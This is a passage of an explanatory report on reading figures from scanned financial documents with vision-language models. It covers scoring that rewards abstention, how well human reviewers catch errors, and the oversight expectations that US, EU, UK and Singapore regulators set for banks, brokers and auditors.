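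#### What a score rewards

According to Garre and colleagues, Chartography's marking rules treat a refusal as wrong unless the expert's answer is that the question can't be answered. This is fair to the extent that experts confirmed that each chart supports an answer. But it means guessing can only help a model's score. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining.

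Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 45 right, while another answers 40, gets them all right and declines the other 60. The first model scores higher, but if each error costs \$200 and each review by a person costs \$4, its 55 errors cost \$11,000, while the second model's 60 reviews cost \$240. Having a person check all 100 would cost \$400.

A test can reward abstention by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-w$ for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $q$ of being right then gains by answering only if

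$$q - (1-q)\,w > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

To match the bank's threshold of 98 per cent, $w$ has to be 49. The costs give the same number, because accepting a wrong figure without review costs \$196 more than reviewing it, which is 49 times the \$4 saved by accepting a correct one.

### How well people review

All of this depends on reviewers finding the errors the system sends them. Munim and colleagues timed four operators on land records. Each operator typed half of the pages from the scan and checked the model's drafts of the other half beside the scan. Checking was 3.0 times faster than typing for index pages and 2.9 times faster for full records.

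Accuracy didn't fall. All fields were right on 59 of 60 checked index pages, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones, which is too small a difference to mean much. For full records, 37 of 60 checked ones were right, compared with 14 of 60 typed ones. This large gap may exaggerate the benefit. A record counted as right only if a long passage of names and addresses exactly matched an earlier transcription, and the model had learned from similar transcriptions, so its drafts probably followed their spelling.

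The deployed system creates the conditions for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though the study didn't measure it. High-confidence pages get a quick check, in which the reviewer sees the values in large type beside the scan and confirms them with one key. Only 19 of the 2,702 index pages that qualified for this check were wrong. A reviewer who pressed the key without looking would be right 99.3 per cent of the time, so a high accuracy rate isn't evidence that reviewers are paying attention. A second person approves every record, but they also see almost only correct pages.

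The chart-correction experiment by He, Peng and colleagues can't show how many errors people miss, because participants had to correct every value before moving on. All the operators in the land-record study could see the scan while they checked, so its results don't show how much seeing the source helped.

A bank can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known errors among the figures they check and removing them afterwards. If reviewers miss 20 of 80 planted errors, the miss rate is 25 per cent, give or take about 10 percentage points. The bank can compare miss rates at the start and end of a shift to see the effect of fatigue. It can also show reviewers the source region for only half of the planted errors to test whether this helps them catch more. The planted errors should include numbers from the wrong column as well as wrong digits.

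## What regulators and auditors expect

No regulator in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Singapore appears to have set an accuracy level for reading financial documents by machine. A bank can measure how many misread figures get past its model and its reviewers, but it therefore has to decide for itself how many to accept. General duties still apply, such as a lender's duty to understand a borrower's finances before lending, whether a person or a model reads the accounts.

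Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to an accuracy rule. It requires "high-risk" systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their makers to declare that level. But it sets no number, doesn't apply until December 2027 and doesn't cover most lending to companies.

### Banks in the United States

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on how banks should develop, validate and control their models, was the main US guidance on the subject from 2011 until April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same guidance.

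The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules, and the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A loan to the invented borrower could involve all of these:

| Step | Within the 2026 guidance? |
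|---|---|
| A vision-language model reads EBITDA of 120,000 from the scan | no, generative AI |
| Code checks that revenue minus costs equals EBITDA | no, fixed rule |
| A spreadsheet divides net debt of 420,000 by 120,000 | no, simple arithmetic |
| A statistical model estimates the chance of default from the ratio | yes |

The guidance therefore covers the model that uses the ratio but not the one that reads the figures. Someone who validates only the default model's statistics would not notice that the model was given the prior year's EBITDA, so a bank has good reason to review both models together.

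Even for the default model, the guidance is not enforceable. The OCC says it won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, which it expects to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also planned to ask banks and others for information about generative AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

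The guidance doesn't cover page readers, but generative AI remains subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. These include the federal safety and soundness standards, which call on a bank to consider a borrower's overall financial condition before committing to lend, and to keep loan documents that support an informed decision. If a bank falls short, its regulator can demand a plan to fix the problem. A bank that routinely approved loans on misread accounts could fail these standards even if it broke no rule about AI.

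#### What examiners may ask

Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US administration currently uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds.

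The framework covers credit decisions. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same logic, a model that reads EBITDA for a loan limit needs tighter controls than the same model summarising a slide deck for a sales meeting.

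Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's components, several of which apply directly to reading documents. A bank may write down what the system is and isn't designed to do, track where its data came from, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events would catch serious errors that barely change the average accuracy. For example, if a model misses the words "in thousands" in one file out of a thousand, the amounts in that file will be a thousand times too small.

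The framework also distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" oversight, where a person approves each output before the bank uses it, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, where a person watches the system and can step in. Checking every figure that goes into a loan limit is human-in-the-loop, while sampling a hundred files a month is closer to human-on-the-loop. The OCC seems to have used human-in-the-loop oversight for the framework itself, since it prepared the text with AI's help and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

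Almost every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could", and Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The OCC also supervises only some US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, often alongside a federal regulator, and that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September.

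### Brokers and investment advisers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025). That section, *GenAI*, identifies summarising documents and extracting information from them as the most common use among FINRA's members. Reading figures from filings is therefore an ordinary case for FINRA.

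FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. FINRA says firms using generative AI "may want to consider" testing accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people check outputs regularly.

FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA now suggests that firms keep detailed logs of what AI agents do, limit the agents' access to the firm's systems and establish clear authority to shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading systems altogether, so an agent that reads an earnings table and then places a trade would go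 against that suggestion.

Investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of that duty requires them to investigate an investment enough that they don't base advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who recommends a bond because a model took the issuer's debt from the wrong column may breach this duty, and the model's good average accuracy would be a weak defence if nobody had looked at the page. The investigation need only be reasonable, so a single error that gets past sensible checks isn't automatically a breach.

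In August, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI. Advisers also have to describe their practices honestly. The SEC's head of enforcement has said that its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. If a firm tells clients that an analyst checks every figure, but the analyst sees only the flagged ones, it has a disclosure problem in addition to any misreadings.

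### Company accounts and audits

Listed companies in the United States must maintain internal control over financial reporting, the processes that give reasonable assurance that their accounts are reliable. Management assesses these controls every year. A control has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected.

These rules can apply to a page reader in two ways. A manufacturer might use one to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. A listed bank might use one to read borrowers' statements, which it uses to work out credit ratings and, from those, how much to set aside for bad loans. In both cases, management needs evidence that its controls would catch a misreading large enough to matter.

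Regulators and auditors judge whether an error is material by the amount of money involved or its effect on someone's judgement, not by the percentage of figures read correctly. SEC staff set out this approach in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 in 1999. Companies often treat 5 per cent as a first rough limit, but the staff warned that smaller errors can be material, such as those that affect compliance with a loan agreement. Suppose a listed company has net debt of 420,000, and its loan agreement limits net debt to 4.0 times EBITDA. Its true EBITDA is 104,000, so the ratio is 4.04 and the company is in breach. If misread invoices raise reported EBITDA by just 1.4 per cent, to 105,500, the ratio falls to 3.98, which hides the breach.

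#### Evidence from converted documents

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, covered scanned documents long before vision-language models existed. Under the standard, original documents are more reliable than ones that have been filmed, digitised or otherwise converted, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. Figures that a model took from scanned contracts have been converted at least twice, first from paper to image and then from image to number.

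The PCAOB amended the standard in 2024 to cover "technology-assisted analysis", which means analysing electronic information with software. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so audits of 2026 calendar-year accounts are the first to use them. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, such as a customer's order or a bank statement, the auditor has a new duty to understand where the information came from and what the company did to it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed the information or whether the company's controls over it work.

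If the company's page reader turned "(1,200)" into "1,200", it changed the information, even though nobody intended the change. Comparing a sample of the figures with the original scans would reveal the error, but comparing them with the company's ledger might not, because the ledger's figures may have come from the same reader.

For information the company produces, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. Checking the figures in a model's output won't reveal omissions, which were GPT-5's main fault on the *FINCRITICALED* pages. To find them, the auditor has to start from the documents and look for each figure in the output.

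In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. It works through a hypothetical example, a tool that flags unusual accounting entries, and sets out what auditors should document about such tools. It adds no new requirements. In a review published at the same time, the FRC found that the largest audit firms generally did not formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality. Without such measurements, a firm will find it harder to show that its approved page-reading tool works.

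### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it lists by purpose. For lending, the list covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026) or to establish their credit score. Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

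How the rules apply to a page reader depends on what the lender does with the figures. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give several examples that bear on lending, from which these classifications follow:

| What the system reads | What the lender assesses | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's balance sheet and income statement | the company | no |
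| The same, plus the finances of an owner who backs the loan | the company | no |
| Only the business figures of an unincorporated firm | the firm | no |
| A person's payslips and bank statements | the person | yes |
| Company accounts or payslips, in one product | companies and people | yes |

The invented borrower is a company, so its scans aren't covered, though a misreading could still lead a lender to refuse it a loan. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while banking law mostly governs a company's credit terms. The third row is less settled than it looks, because the same draft counts sole traders as natural persons even when they act commercially. The distinction seems to depend on using only business data, which is hard to guarantee when a sole trader has one bank account for everything.

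A lender can't avoid the rules for personal loans by arguing that the page reader only prepares data. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat several AI systems as one system when together they influence a decision about a person. The exemption for preparatory work doesn't apply where that work feeds outputs that materially influence the case, and an income figure from a payslip goes straight into the credit score. Having a person approve each decision doesn't change the classification. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* adds that a product with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is.

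The guidelines are not yet final. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which must also be tested, keep logs and allow human oversight. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires these systems to help their overseers stay aware of it. A lender could meet that requirement more convincingly by planting errors and measuring how often reviewers miss them than by putting a warning on the screen.

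In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms using AI for retail clients that their existing duties still apply, including the duty to act in clients' best interests, and that management remains responsible. It also expects firms to test the tools and keep records of how they use AI, including the data sources and any later changes. It did not set an accuracy level.

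### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. Its principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and cover quantitative methods with qualitative as well as numerical inputs or outputs. They make no exception for generative AI. A vision-language model that turns a scan into figures could therefore count as a model in the UK but not in the US.

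If a vision model used to read documents counts as a model under the principles, the bank must list it in an inventory, rate its importance, have someone independent validate it and restrict its use where it performs badly. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. They don't cover smaller lenders, although these are probably more likely to buy a document-reading model from a supplier and less able to test it.

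In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on draft guidelines that explicitly covered generative AI and agents. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The proposed controls covered data, human oversight, testing, suppliers and changes to the system. MAS proposed a one-year transition period after it issues the final version. A model that reads a borrower's accounts would rate high on reliance if its figures went directly into the credit file, and lower if an analyst entered the figures independently and used the model's output only for comparison.

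### Tagging rules as an alternative to reading

Regulators can also reduce misreading by requiring companies to publish figures in a form that software can read directly, rather than from an image. The SEC's Inline XBRL requirement does this for the financial statements of listed companies. The EU has a similar rule, the European Single Electronic Format, for companies with securities on its regulated markets. These companies must publish their annual reports as web pages, and any that prepare consolidated accounts under international accounting standards must tag those accounts in Inline XBRL.

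US companies tag individual amounts in the notes to their financial statements. Under the EU format, companies tag individual amounts in the main statements but mostly tag the notes as whole blocks of text, so software can find the note on leases but still has to work out which number in it is the lease debt due next year.

Both regimes still leave out most charts, private companies such as the invented borrower, and the monthly figures that a lender wants between reports. But a lender can require in the loan agreement that the borrower send a spreadsheet, or an export from its accounting software, along with the signed PDF. Code can then compare the two. A model can still pick the wrong cell from the spreadsheet, and the signed PDF remains the version that counts in a dispute. If a small borrower keeps its books on paper, the lender will still have to read the scan.

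### The duties of a lender that reads scans

Suppose the bank in the running example is a US national bank that buys its page reader from a supplier and uses it for loans to private companies. No single text lists all its duties, but the duties described above overlap a good deal. The table matches them to checks and records that the bank can produce. Some of the duties come from rules for other kinds of firm, and the bank could adopt them voluntarily.

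| Duty | Where it comes from | Check or record |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted use | OCC framework | list of document types and fields; everything else goes to a person |
| Test accuracy before use | FINRA suggestions, SS1/23 | error rate on the bank's own scans, for each kind of error |
| Base decisions on sound information | safety and soundness standards, advisers' duty of care | sum checks and comparison with earlier accounts |
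| Check completeness | AS 1105 | list of expected figures, with a count of blanks |
| Know where data came from | OCC framework | source link for every figure |
| Have people review outputs | OCC framework, FINRA suggestions | abstention below a set confidence, and planted errors to test reviewers |
| Watch for rare, harmful errors | OCC framework | separate counts of missed unit scales, wrong columns and lost signs |
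| Control changes | FINRA suggestions, SS1/23 | repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or image setting changes |

#### Validating the reader

The supplier's test results are a starting point, but the documents it tested on may look nothing like the bank's. Under the US agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, using a supplier doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility.

The bank has to choose an error limit and be able to defend it. Suppose it decides that fewer than 1 per cent of the figures that go into debt limits may be wrong. If it tests $n$ figures and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit when

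$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge 299$$

At three figures per loan (borrowings, cash and EBITDA), that takes about 100 files. This is a minimum because errors cluster within files. A result for clean PDFs doesn't carry over to phone photos of paper accounts. The bank should set the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the model achieved.

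#### Writing it down and supervising it

The most useful document is probably a short one that states the system's purpose and owner, the permitted document types, the error limit and the reason for it, and the conditions for switching the system off. An examiner can compare it with what staff do. If it allows the system to read only typed income statements and balance sheets, but the loan files contain EBITDA figures the system took from bar charts, the bank has a problem even if the figures are right.

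Supervision needs a named person with the time and authority to reject a figure. The bank should also have a contract that obliges the supplier to announce model changes in advance. Otherwise, the supplier could replace the model without warning, and the bank would be using a model it has not tested while the validation report on file covers the old one.

#### Keeping the evidence

The legal minimum for keeping records can be short. Under Regulation B, the US rule on equal access to credit, a lender that turns down a company with revenue above $1 million must keep the application records for 60 days after giving notice, or for 12 months if the company asks in writing for the reasons. By contrast, US brokers must keep many records for three or six years, and auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven.

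A loan can last longer than any of these retention periods. If a bank wants to be able to explain a figure of 102,000 in year four, it is sensible to keep the records for the life of the loan plus whatever time remains for a legal claim.

To reconstruct what happened, the bank needs the model's answer, the original file as the borrower sent it, the model version, the prompt, the image setting and the name of anyone who changed the figure. The image setting affects how large the digits are when they reach the model, so a rerun at a different setting may not reproduce the error.

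The borrower can also help check the figures. If the bank refuses the loan because net debt is "4.12 times EBITDA", it can send the borrower the figures behind that ratio without waiting for a written request. The borrower can then point out any error that made the ratio appear to breach the limit.

### Should there be an accuracy rule?

The argument for a specific rule starts with the vagueness of the current texts. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out AI for themselves. A large bank can hire people to do that, but a small one may trust its supplier's brochure. With a common standard, suppliers would have to compete on the same measure, and a borrower harmed by a misreading would have a standard to cite. Federal agencies have left AI agents out of their guidance, and state attorneys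 general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

On the other side, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks must still meet existing expectations in the meantime. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also thinks examiners have usable tools without new rules. The technology is changing fast enough that a chart-reading standard based on the best scores without tools in July 2026 would have been out of date by November.

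A more basic difficulty is deciding what the number would measure. Weights-and-measures officials can allow a petrol pump an error of about half a per cent because a litre is the same everywhere, but accuracy in reading a page depends on what the tester counts. Under a "95 per cent accurate" rule, Llama 4 Maverick would pass on the share of marked facts it preserved in *FINCRITICALED* but fail on the share of pages free of critical errors. MinerU2.5 would pass on numbers but fail badly on monetary units. A single limit would also be too strict for a figure that nobody uses and far too loose for a borrower at 3.95 times EBITDA.

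These objections apply more to a universal pass mark than to a common way of measuring errors. Regulators could require lenders to report errors per requested field, and to count wrong columns, signs and unit scales separately, while still letting each lender set its own error limit. The AI Act's requirement to declare accuracy is a step in this direction, although it leaves the choice of measure fairly open.

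Lenders that test their own systems might choose easy documents. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a private set of scans, changing it regularly and having every lender's system read it. Comparing the results would also show whether systems that passed their lenders' own tests are misreading the same pages in the same way, which no single lender can see.
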